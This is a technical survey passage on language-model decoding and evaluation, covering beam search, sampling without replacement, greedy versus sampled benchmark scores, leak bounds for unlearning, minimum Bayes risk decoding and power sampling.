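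The share of probability that ten candidates can hold falls quickly with length. If a model gives one token 0.9 and another 0.1 at every position, a three-token answer has only eight versions, so ten candidates cover them all. For longer answers, the ten most probable versions are the one with no less likely token and nine with exactly one. Together they hold 70% of the probability at 10 tokens, 24% at 20 tokens and 0.005% at 100 tokens. When ten random samples are used to estimate a probability instead, the typical error is at most 0.16 at any length.

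The remaining difference between the averages is also likely to be large. Long beam candidates tend to be near-copies, so they agree with one another more than the model's other answers do, which makes the model appear more certain than it is. Kim and Rush found that a beam misses most of the probability even for sentences of ordinary length.

In Fadeeva and colleagues' tests, the advantage of beam search became negligible for answers of about seven tokens. They limited answers to 20 tokens, so the tests don't cover longer ones.

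Fadeeva and colleagues also tried a mixture that removes the truncation error. It takes some candidates from a beam and weights them by their exact probabilities. It draws the rest by sampling with the beam's outputs excluded, and divides the remaining probability equally among these samples. The samples provide an estimate of μ_out, which the plain beam leaves out. When the beam holds little probability, as with a long answer, the result is close to ordinary sampling. On short answers the mixture sometimes beat the plain beam, but the best split varied between datasets, so they recommend the plain beam for short answers.

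### Lower bounds for memorised text

A partial sum is sometimes useful without rescaling. Probabilities are never negative, so the sum over some of the outputs in a group is at most the total for the group.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, use a beam's candidates to measure how likely a model is to reproduce its training text, which matters for privacy and copyright. They give the model 50 tokens of a text and estimate the probability that its next 50 tokens match the original with at most five token edits. Even if only two tokens could be substituted, more than a trillion continuations would qualify, too many to check individually.

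Sampling takes a lot of computation because the event is rare. If its probability is 1%, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000. Cooper and colleagues instead run a beam search of width 20, which takes about as much computation as 20 samples. They keep the candidates close enough to the original and add up their exact probabilities under a sampler restricted to the 40 most probable tokens at each step, a common setting.

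Beam search suits this task because memorised text is unusually probable. A 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% must average at least 0.87 per token, and it can depart from the most probable token at most nine times. Such a continuation is likely to survive pruning. Beam candidates also tend to resemble one another, which is an advantage here because the aim is to find near-copies of the memorised text.

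Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if its bound reached 0.1%. Of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, 2.57% were extractable when near-copies counted and 1.42% when only exact copies did. When they checked only the greedy output for near-copies, they found 1.62%. Rates were close to zero for passages written after the model's training data ended.

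The effect was larger for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and *The Great Gatsby*. Counting near-copies added 1,606 passages, 1,289 of which had no chance of appearing word for word. One had a 78% probability once the count included copies with different spacing around a dash.

The bound can be far too low, or zero, if the search drops every near-copy of the text at an early step. A low bound is therefore only weak evidence that the model cannot reproduce the text, although a high bound proves that it can.

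### Sampling without replacement

A list can avoid duplicates and still give an unbiased average if chance decides which outputs enter it. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) does this with a randomised beam search. It builds on a known trick, which adds an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to the log-probability of every output. The output with the highest noisy score is an exact sample from the model. The k highest are k samples without replacement, meaning that each draw excludes the outputs already drawn.

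A program cannot add noise to every output, so the search works from the top down. It gives each partial output a noisy score equal to the highest score among all its possible completions, which it can draw at random without listing them:

1. Draw a noisy score for the empty partial output.
2. Draw scores for its one-token extensions, on the condition that the highest equals the score of the partial output they extend.
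3. Keep the k extensions with the highest scores and repeat until all outputs have ended.

Unlike ordinary beam search, this search gives each partial output the score of its best completion, so it drops nothing that could have reached the top k.

The average must then correct for probable outputs being more likely to be drawn. Kool and colleagues weight each output by p/q, where p is its probability and q is the chance that its noisy score exceeds a threshold, set at the (k + 1)th highest noisy score. In the worked example with a threshold of −1.5, BC has a q of 0.80 and a weight of 0.36/0.80 = 0.45. An A output has a q of 0.36 and a weight of 0.10/0.36 = 0.28, nearly three times its probability, because it also stands for similar outputs that were not drawn.

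This estimate is unbiased, but it varies a lot from run to run. Dividing by the sum of the weights reduces the variation but adds a small bias, which disappears as the list grows. In tests estimating the average BLEU of translations for three sentences, the rescaled version varied much less than ordinary sampling at temperatures below 0.5, with no visible bias. At 0.5 the two were about equal. Kool and colleagues did not test the unaltered distribution at temperature 1, where their model's average translation scored below 10 BLEU.

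Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020) extend the idea to training in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement*. Of the estimators they tested, only their unbiased one was consistently among the best for both concentrated and spread-out distributions. High variance remains the usual objection to weights of this kind, and *QuasiMoTTo* cites it as a reason to change how the samples are drawn instead.

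## Judging a model by one decoded output

Most tests of language models decode one output for each input and score it. The score depends on the decoder as well as the model, since another decoder could have returned a different output. With greedy decoding or beam search, the score also reflects only one point in the model's distribution. A tester who treats that one output as representative of the model can miss outputs it produces occasionally, or mistake one of many answers for the only one.

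Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a question with a probability of 1%. Greedy decoding may return the same safe answer every time the tester asks. In 100 samples, the probability of at least one dangerous answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Even 100 safe samples do not rule out a dangerous answer, because one with a probability of 3% would still fail to appear about 5% of the time.

Suppose a user asks which city to visit, and the model names Lisbon in 30% of samples, Rome in 29% and dozens of other cities in the rest. Greedy decoding names Lisbon every time, just as it would for a model that names Lisbon in 99% of samples. If an update moved one percentage point from Lisbon to Rome, greedy decoding would name Rome every time, although the model had hardly changed.

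*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) describes an alternative to judging a model by one output. The tester fixes the model, the prompt and the settings, collects many responses, groups those that mean the same thing, and counts each group. Without the grouping, different wordings of the same answer would be counted separately. The method needs only the outputs, so it also works for models that a company offers over the internet. With 100 samples, the estimate for Lisbon would usually fall within 9 percentage points of 30%.

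Some practitioners already look at many outputs. In interviews for *Beyond One Output* (2026), people who write prompts reported that a single output can mislead them. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times.

### Faults in the mode and faults in the model

Researchers have often blamed translation models or their training for short, empty or copied translations. Eikema and Aziz object that these translations mostly came from beam search or exact search. They are evidence about the model only if its mode, the single most probable output, summarizes the distribution well. That is plausible for a classifier that puts most of its probability on one label, but not for a translation model whose most probable outputs are rare among its samples. Yoshida and colleagues' calculation supports the objection by showing that even a perfectly trained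 model can have a bad mode.

Eikema and Aziz recommend checking whether a fault also appears in samples from the model before attributing it to a design decision or to maximum likelihood training. If beam search outputs are too short but samples are not, a new training method may be the wrong fix.

People who use a translation service read its decoded outputs. If the service runs beam search and a translation turns "she" into "he", the reader gets a bad translation even if the model's samples get the pronoun right. Eikema and Aziz accept that criticism of the mode, the model's most probable output, is "perfectly reasonable" where approximate MAP decoding is the only workable option.

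The right test therefore depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to release a system should test it with the decoder it will use, while someone deciding what to repair also needs sampled outputs. Chat systems mostly sample, so testing them with greedy decoding can produce loops that users rarely see and miss bad answers that users do get.

A model that produces good samples can still have errors. Shi and colleagues' German–English model gave the empty translation a probability of about one in 7,600, although its training data contained no empty sentences. A set of 1,000 samples has about an 88% chance of missing an output that rare, but a search for the most probable output can find it.

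### Greedy and sampled scores on benchmarks

A model's greedy score can be much higher or lower than the average accuracy of its samples. Suppose greedy decoding returns the model's most probable answer to every question. If the right answer always has a probability of 60%, greedy decoding scores 100%, while samples average 60%. If the right answer always has a probability of 40% and one wrong answer has 45%, greedy decoding scores 0%, while samples average 40%.

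Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared greedy decoding with ancestral sampling on seven benchmarks in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, drawing 16 to 128 outputs per question. The table gives results for four models on HumanEval (164 programming problems), GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems) and Arena-Hard (500 difficult requests, scored by how often a judge prefers the answer to a baseline model's).

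| Model | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, sampled | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | Arena-Hard, greedy | Arena-Hard, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 80.1 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.5 | 31.8 | 67.6 | 64.4 | 23.5 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.7 | 48.2 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 23.7 | 16.1 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 48.2 | 35.7 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Greedy decoding usually scored higher than sampling, by as much as 27 points. The choice of decoder also changed which model looked better. On HumanEval, Llama-3-8B beat Yi-1.5-6B by 10 points with greedy decoding but trailed it by 4 with sampling. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B were nearly tied with greedy decoding, but Llama-3-8B led with sampling.

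On AlpacaEval, a set of simpler open-ended requests, however, sampling scored higher for six of the seven models, though most of these gains were smaller than the typical difference between two sampling runs.

One mathematics question shows how a greedy score can overstate a model's ability. Manny has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents will not sign him up again if the cost per class attended is more than $10. He must attend six, so he can miss four. Qwen2-7B's greedy output gave the right answer, but 89% of its 128 samples were wrong. The greedy solution reached 4 by luck, because it calculated that each class cost $6 and then subtracted those 6 dollars from the 10 classes. Song and colleagues nonetheless present this as a success for greedy decoding.

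Song and colleagues found that scores varied least between runs on tests with short or multiple-choice answers, which they attribute to the limited range of possible answers. Scores also vary less on larger tests. Their multiple-choice test had 3,000 questions, against 164 in HumanEval, so with the same randomness per question, the HumanEval average would vary about four times as much. One sample per question can therefore give a fairly precise average on a large benchmark, even though it reveals little about any single question.

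They also scored the best of several samples for each question, chosen by an oracle that knows the right answer. By this measure, Llama-3-8B could outperform GPT-4-Turbo on three benchmarks. This is weak evidence of knowledge on multiple-choice questions, because 32 random guesses among four options include the right one 99.99% of the time.

### Tests in which sampling wins or makes no difference

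Greedy decoding can score higher or lower than sampling, depending on the model. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested two 1.5-billion-parameter models on six mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math averaged 22.8% with greedy decoding and 19.9% with sampling at temperature 0.6. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a reasoning model, averaged 38.7% with greedy decoding and 53.6% with sampling.

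Jiang and colleagues attribute the reasoning model's low greedy score to endless repetition. Their token limits may explain part of the gap between its greedy and sampled scores, because they allowed sampled answers up to 32,768 tokens and greedy answers only 12,288. An answer stuck in a loop would fail under either limit, but a long, sound solution might need more than 12,288 tokens.

Greedy decoding also made it harder to compare training methods. Jiang and colleagues trained the reasoning model on small sets of problems picked by four methods. With sets of 56 problems, the resulting models had nearly the same average scores when sampled, from 56.8% to 57.3%, but their greedy averages ranged from 39.3% to 45.1%. Greedy scores also varied more between training runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 9.6 points, compared with at most 1.0 for sampled scores.

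Other recent comparisons fall on both sides:

- **Sampling scored lower.** In *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), a test of whether models can write out tree-structured expressions and recover them, Phi-4's accuracy fell from 35.7% with greedy decoding to 30.7% at temperature 0.4 and 13.9% at temperature 1.
- **Sampling scored higher.** *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to 2 bits per parameter. Moving from greedy decoding to temperature 0.6 raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0% and cut the share of outputs with loops from 28.8% to 18.0%. A smaller compressed model scored about 16% to 17% either way.
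- **The decoder made little difference.** *EVALOOOP* (2025) counts how many rounds of writing and summarising code a model can sustain. Across 13 models, the average was 6.38 with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), which asks models to write code for 3D objects, the scores of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro at temperatures 0, 0.7 and 1 were within one standard deviation of each other.

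Averages can be equal, as in *EVALOOOP*, even when some models gain and others lose. The mixed results fit Zenn and Geiping's finding that a stronger preference for probable answers does not reliably improve accuracy.

Researchers often justify testing models with greedy decoding by pointing to the scores it gives. *The Communication Bottleneck* defends greedy decoding partly because it gave the highest accuracy, and predicts that moderate temperatures would not change the ranking of models. But only one model was tested at other temperatures, and Song and colleagues found that sampling can lower some models' scores much more than others'.

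### Greedy tests that do not repeat

The other common reason for greedy tests is reproducibility. In principle, greedy decoding always returns the same output, but a hosted model's output may vary. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured the longest sequence of repeated letters that a model can count exactly. The researchers requested temperature 0 throughout, but 33 of the 205 models did not let users set it, including OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family and Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onward. A single output from such a model is one random sample, drawn with settings that the company chose.

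The researchers then measured ten models five times each. Nine had no temperature control, and the tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran at temperature 0. Its five results were 370, 424, 407, 370 and 370 letters, the widest spread of the ten. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore did not make the hosted model give the same result every time, although one model is too few to show that doing so never helps.

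### Leaks and harmful answers over many samples

An average score can be enough for a mathematics test, but one bad output may matter a great deal when the test concerns private data or dangerous instructions. Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it no longer reveals certain information. Tests of these methods usually check one greedy answer per question.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, replace the single decoded output with an upper bound on the probability of a leak. They draw n samples, count the leaks, and calculate a bound that holds with a chosen confidence. If there are no leaks, the bound is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With α = 5%, it is 3.0% for 100 samples without leaks and 0.3% for 1,024.

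For graded scores, such as the overlap between an output and the secret text, the upper bound on the probability of exceeding a threshold is the share of samples above it plus a margin of √(ln(1/α) / 2n). With 1,024 samples and α = 5%, the margin is 3.8 points. It is wider than the margin for yes-or-no scores because it covers every threshold at once and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

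They applied the first bound to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Greedy decoding suggested that the model had forgotten them. Samples still contained correct answers, and the upper limit on the leak probability was above 10% for 38% of the questions. This limit is not an estimate of the leak probability, and with few samples it is high even when nothing leaks. For example, 28 clean samples give a limit just above 10% when α is 5%.

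On a set of questions about invented authors, the greedy scores of two simple unlearning methods matched the averages of their samples but could not show how much the samples varied. For one question, methods with identical greedy scores had clearly different distributions. Scholten and colleagues therefore suggest adding twice the standard deviation to the average when comparing methods during development. With this adjustment, an average leak score of 0.3 stays at 0.3 if every sample scores the same, but rises to 0.7 if the standard deviation is 0.2.

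They found a similar problem with harmful requests. Three chat or base models mostly looked safe under greedy decoding, but the bounds from 1,024 samples showed a considerable risk of toxic answers.

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measure the worst of k samples, which matters if someone can ask the same question repeatedly. They draw 200 samples per question and average the worst score over all groups of k. The table gives their results for the questions about invented authors, using ancestral sampling. A score of 0.5 means that, on average, half of the questions had at least one leak among k samples.

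| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| RULE, their own method | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The retrained model never saw these authors, yet it still reaches 0.622 with 128 samples, so much of the score at that sample size must come from lucky guesses or errors in the automatic scoring. It is therefore more useful to compare NPO, a widely used method, with the retrained model than to look at its raw scores alone. NPO removed about 69% of the excess over the retrained model when k was 1 and 53% when k was 128. Repeated sampling does expose more of what NPO left behind, but far less than the rise in its raw scores suggests.

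Reisizadeh and colleagues report that the methods mostly ranked in the same order under greedy decoding and at every sampling setting. There were exceptions, such as LoUK, which leaked less than BLUR-NPO with one sample but more with 128. A greedy test may therefore be good enough to choose between methods, though not to establish that a secret is safe.

Whether a model refuses a harmful request can also vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, using four temperatures and five random seeds at each. Another model classified each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Across the 20 runs, the classification changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. Even at temperature 0, it changed for 5% to 12%, partly because the judging model was inconsistent.

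A single response from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time when Larsen pooled the temperatures, 98.7% with greedy decoding, and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one sample per prompt for greedy tests, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when pooling temperatures. These sample sizes suit finding the most common verdict but are too small to find rare failures. Larsen's stability measure can also miss common failures, because a prompt that a model refuses 16 times and answers 4 times counts as stable.

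Sampling does not always reveal more harm than greedy decoding. In Larsen's tests, compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1, perhaps because the responses were less coherent.

### Why reference-based scores favour the mode

Many tests score an output by its similarity to a human reference. Suppose translators choose wording A for a sentence 60% of the time and wording B 40% of the time, and the test checks for an exact match with one translator's version. A system that always writes A matches 60% of the time, while one that writes A and B as often as the translators do matches only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

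The same holds for softer measures of similarity. Each possible output has some average score against the human references, and a system gets the highest expected score by always returning the output with the best average, since any variety mixes in outputs with lower averages. The best output is the most common human wording under exact matching and a typical wording under softer measures. More references reduce the penalty for variety without removing it. If the test accepts a match with any of five translators, the two systems score 99% and 96%.

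A developer who picks a decoder by a score such as METEOR will tend to prefer beam search to sampling, even if samples match human text better in length and vocabulary. In Eikema and Aziz's tests, beam search scored higher on METEOR than single samples did, probably partly because the metric is biased toward beam search and partly because the samples contained real mistakes.

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, prove a more general trade-off between accuracy and naturalness in translation. They define accuracy as the average score against a reference or the source sentence, and naturalness as how closely the distribution of a system's translations, over all inputs, matches text originally written in the target language. As the required naturalness increases, the best achievable accuracy stays the same or falls. A system far from this limit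 can improve on both, but near it, improving one reduces the other.

They give the example of the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". The translation "My teacher is nice" is natural but omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" includes this but sounds odd. They argue that nearly all practical cases involve some trade-off. Their argument depends on defining natural English without reference to the language of the source text, which seems reasonable.

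Flamich and colleagues also examined systems from WMT24, the 2024 round of an annual translation competition. Unbabel's system led on the automatic measures, but human raters preferred others. Its ratings were strong for accuracy and weaker for fluency, and Flamich and colleagues conclude that its developers had clearly optimised it for Comet, a learned accuracy measure.

Their experiments estimate naturalness by the average perplexity of the translations under a separate language model, with lower perplexity counting as more natural. They do not measure variety directly, and a decoder that always returns stock phrases could do well on perplexity. A test for lost variety has to compare whole sets of outputs, for example by their word frequencies.

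The same problem arises when models simulate surveys. If 60 of 100 people answer yes, predicting yes for everyone is right for 60 of them but gives a distribution of 100% yes. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that prompts that improve the match with individual respondents can worsen the match with the overall distribution. Sampling does not help if the model itself puts nearly all its probability on one answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found that asking models to state the expected distribution cut the error against human survey data by more than half.

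### What to report

Researchers who publish a score should name the decoder and every setting that can change its output. For sampling, these are the temperature, any cutoff such as top-p, and the token limit. For beam search, they include the width, the length correction and the stopping rule. Researchers should also say when a hosted model allows no control over its temperature, as the counting study did by flagging such models in its data. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* notes that differences in temperature already make published results hard to compare.

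The report should also give the number of samples per input and how the tester combined them. An average, a majority verdict and the worst of 128 samples measure different things. For a rare failure, the count is more useful than a verdict, because a reader who sees "no leaks in 100 samples" can tell that a leak probability of 3% is still possible.

Finally, the report should state how much the score varies and why. Repeated sampling shows how much the score depends on chance in decoding, and resampling the questions shows how much it depends on which questions the test contains. The survey study gives separate intervals for variation between random draws and variation between its 340 respondents. A greedy score varies little or not at all between decoding runs, but it can vary as much as any sampled score when the questions are resampled.

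## Other ways to choose an output

A search for the most probable output scores each output only by its own probability, so the probability of a good answer is split among its different wordings. Under minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, similar outputs raise each other's scores.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

MBR decoding aims at the output with the highest expected utility:

y* = the h that maximises Σ_y P(y | x) × u(y, h)

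The utility u(y, h) measures how similar a candidate h is to another possible output y, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's own outputs take the place of human references. Suppose a model can write only three translations of a sentence:

| Candidate | Probability | Similarity to "hard" | Similarity to "heavily" | Similarity to empty | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is raining hard" | 0.35 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.55 |
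| "It is raining heavily" | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| (empty) | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The first candidate's expected utility is 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.55, so MBR decoding returns it rather than the mode, which is the empty output. If the utility were 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, each candidate's expected utility would equal its probability, and MBR decoding would return the mode. Eikema and Aziz therefore describe MAP decoding as MBR decoding with a very strict utility that nobody would use to judge translations. Self-consistency, the majority vote over final answers, is also a special case of MBR decoding, with a utility of 1 when two solutions reach the same answer and 0 otherwise.

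A real model has too many outputs to list, so Eikema and Aziz use samples both as candidates and as stand-ins for references:

1. Draw S outputs by ancestral sampling.
2. Compare each one with all S and average the similarities.
3. Return the output with the highest average.

This takes S² comparisons, or 900 for 30 samples. Earlier neural systems took the candidates and their weights from beam search, and their developers reported needing very large beams. An occasional empty output among the samples does little harm, because it resembles none of the others and scores close to zero.

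Eikema and Aziz tested the rule with 30 samples and METEOR as the utility. The table gives METEOR scores against human references. The last column shows the score if someone who knew the reference picked the best of the 30 samples.

| Data | Beam search | One sample | MBR decoding | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain, all six directions | 29.4 | 25.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Test set, English and German | 37.1 | 23.6 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
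| Test sets, Nepali and Sinhala | 24.3 | 21.8 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

MBR decoding scored far higher than a single sample and beat beam search on two of the three rows. The lead over beam search is weak evidence of better translations because MBR decoding chose its outputs by METEOR, which was also the evaluation metric. On the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, the gain also came entirely from translating out of English. Beam search was slightly ahead for translation into English (17.2 against 16.6 for Nepali and 18.4 against 17.7 for Sinhala). For English and German, the 30 samples contained translations good enough to beat beam search, but MBR decoding did not select them. Eikema and Aziz suggest that more samples might close the gap.

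### What the similarity measure adds

MBR decoding still returns one output per input, so its outputs vary less than the model's samples do. The utility also biases which outputs it chooses. Müller and Sennrich drew up to 100 samples per sentence and measured the length of the chosen translations under several utilities. Some utilities emphasise precision, the share of the candidate's words or characters that also occur in the text it is compared with, which can easily be high for a short candidate. Others emphasise recall, the share of that text that the candidate covers, which tends to be high for a long one.

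| Utility | Danish–Esperanto, average tokens | German–French, average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| chrF weighted towards precision | 10.63 | 18.02 |
| BLEU | 11.51 | 19.55 |
| METEOR | 12.23 | 20.38 |
| chrF weighted towards recall | 12.50 | 20.89 |
| (Human references) | 11.91 | 20.19 |

Every row used the same samples, so the differences come from the utility. Müller and Sennrich tried to cancel the preference by comparing each pair in both directions and averaging the results, but the translations were still shorter than the references.

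Common words also appeared too often, though less so than with beam search. A rare word appears in few samples, so a translation that contains it overlaps less with the others and scores lower than one with a more common word.

MBR decoding did much better than beam search when the training data contained copies of the source sentence. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, around half of the beam search outputs were copies, compared with fewer than 10% of the MBR outputs. When copies made up between 5% and 25% of the data, MBR decoding scored more than 10 BLEU points higher than beam search on Arabic–German. Müller and Sennrich acknowledge that the test is artificial, since developers can easily remove copies.

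MBR decoding avoids bad outputs that are rare among the samples, even if one of them is the most probable output, but it can still choose a bad output that is common among them. Suppose a share c of the samples are identical copies, and the rest are translations with an average similarity of 0.4 to one another and 0 to the copy. A copy then scores c and a translation scores 0.4 × (1 − c), so MBR decoding chooses the copy once c exceeds about 29%.

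Müller and Sennrich also trained a system on medical texts and tested it on four other subjects. MBR decoding beat beam search on two of them, and it produced fewer hallucinations, which they defined as translations with almost no overlap with the reference. On medical texts, MBR decoding approached the quality of beam search as the number of samples grew but did not overtake it. Adding candidates kept improving the translations, unlike widening the beam.

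### Quality-based reranking and translation in 2026

Quality-based reranking replaces the comparison between samples with a separate model that scores a translation from the source sentence alone. A program draws N candidates, scores each one and returns the highest:

y* = the y in the candidate set that maximises QE(x, y)

With quality estimation (QE), the translation model's probabilities affect only which candidates enter the pool, so the result depends heavily on the scorer. A larger pool is more likely to contain a translation that the scorer overrates. Imperfect scores cause the same problem in a search over reasoning steps.

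Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, describe MBR decoding and reranking as two widely used strategies for translation with large language models. They drew 1,024 candidates per sentence from three Qwen3 models and a specialised translation model, TowerPlus-2B, translating from English into Spanish, Russian and German. For that many candidates, reranking needs 1,024 scores per sentence and MBR decoding needs more than a million comparisons.

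Most developers give every sentence the same number of candidates, which wastes computation. With TowerPlus-2B, about 60% of sentences reached at least 95% of their possible gain by 128 candidates, while the others kept improving. Sentences gained more from a large pool when the model was less certain of its greedy translation. The correlation between uncertainty and gain was 0.57 to 0.69 for MBR decoding and 0.35 to 0.43 for reranking. Uncertainty was a poor predictor of how many candidates a sentence needed.

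The higher scores for MBR decoding may partly reflect how they were measured. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues used the learned metric COMET-22 both to choose the MBR outputs and to grade them, but chose the reranked outputs with a different scorer. They warn that gains measured this way may not carry over to other metrics.

The same problem affects competitions. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, caution that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use reranking or MBR decoding, and leave the official ranking to human judges.

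Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) use language models as judges in their entry to the 2026 competition, *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*. A model writes candidates one after another and is prompted to refine its work. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs, and the one with the most votes wins. On the 2025 test data, this was clearly better than scoring each candidate separately. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, because 16 candidates already make 120 pairs.

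### Temperature, top-k and top-p sampling

Sampling rules that adjust the next-token probabilities are meant to produce varied text with fewer mistakes than ancestral sampling. They work one token at a time and need almost no extra computation.

- **Temperature** raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results.
- **Top-k sampling** keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales.
- **Top-p sampling** keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total reaches p and rescales.
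- **Epsilon sampling** keeps every token whose probability is above a fixed cutoff and rescales.

Suppose the next token has five possible values. The table gives each one's probability under each rule, in per cent.

| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 50 | 25 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 73.4 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
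| Top-k, k = 2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 55.6 | 27.8 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Epsilon, cutoff 5% | 51.5 | 25.8 | 15.5 | 7.2 | 0 |

Zenn and Geiping note that a low temperature makes improbable tokens rarer but removes none of them, so every output the model could write remains possible. The three cutoffs instead make some outputs impossible and leave the remaining tokens in their original proportions.

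Wang and colleagues explain why a fixed k works poorly for text. If 200 tokens are equally good, a k of 50 removes three-quarters of them, while top-p sampling at 95% keeps 190. If one token has a probability of 98%, a k of 50 keeps 49 unlikely alternatives, while top-p sampling keeps only that token.

The probability a cutoff removes at each step adds up over a long output, and the cutoff also affects decoding rules that use samples. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues sampled their candidates with a cutoff of 0.5%, so their MBR decoding estimates expected utility under a truncated version of the model.

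### Raising whole sequences to a power

Low temperature favours probable tokens. The power distribution favours probable outputs:

π(y | x) = P(y | x)^α / Σ P(y′ | x)^α

The sum runs over all possible outputs y′, and α is greater than 1. As α grows, the distribution concentrates on the most probable output, whereas lowering the temperature leads to greedy decoding. Zenn and Geiping show that the power distribution maximizes average log-probability plus 1/α times entropy, which measures the variety of outputs.

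In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) proposed this distribution as a target for reasoning problems and proved that sampling at a low temperature does not produce it. The worked example from the first section shows the difference for squaring, which corresponds to α = 2 and to a temperature of 0.5.

| Output | Model | Temperature 0.5 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five A outputs together | 50% | 59.5% | 26.2% |
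| BC | 36% | 37.6% | 67.8% |
| BD | 4% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Empty | 10% | 2.4% | 5.2% |

The low temperature makes A more common because A is the most probable first token, but the power distribution makes A much less common because every complete output that begins with A is improbable.

The difference comes from rescaling. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the token probabilities and divides them by their sum at every position. After A, five equally likely tokens give a sum of 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. After B, the sum is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Dividing by the smaller sum makes the A outputs more likely relative to the B outputs. The power distribution rescales only once, over whole outputs, so it doesn't give this increase to a beginning with many unlikely continuations.

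Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, turn this into a formula for the next token v:

π(v) ∝ P(v)^α × ζ(v)

Here ζ(v) is the sum, over all ways of completing the output after v, of the completion's probability raised to the power α. In the example, ζ is 0.2 for A, 0.82 for B and 1 for the end-of-sequence token. The weights are 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, 0.16 × 0.82 = 0.131 and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so A's share of the total is 26.2%. Beam search has no such estimate of what follows.

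### Samplers for the power distribution

No program can add up ζ over all completions of a long answer, so Karan and Du use a method from statistics, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two probabilities:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/α.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Accept the new text with probability min(1, r), where r = [P(new) / P(old)]^α × q(old) / q(new), and q is the chance that the rewriting step produces that text.
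4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block.

With α = 4 and equal values of q, the program always accepts a text twice as probable as the old one and accepts a text half as probable one time in 16. Given enough repetitions, the results follow the power distribution. With ten repetitions per block, the program generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Ji and colleagues instead estimate ζ for each of the most probable next tokens by writing several short continuations and averaging the continuations' probabilities, each raised to the power α − 1. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes many candidates in parallel at temperature 1/α, without looking ahead, and gives each a weight. At every step, the program multiplies each candidate's weight by the sum of the next-token probabilities, each raised to the power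 α, which is the sum that temperature sampling divides by. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, the program duplicates those and drops the others.

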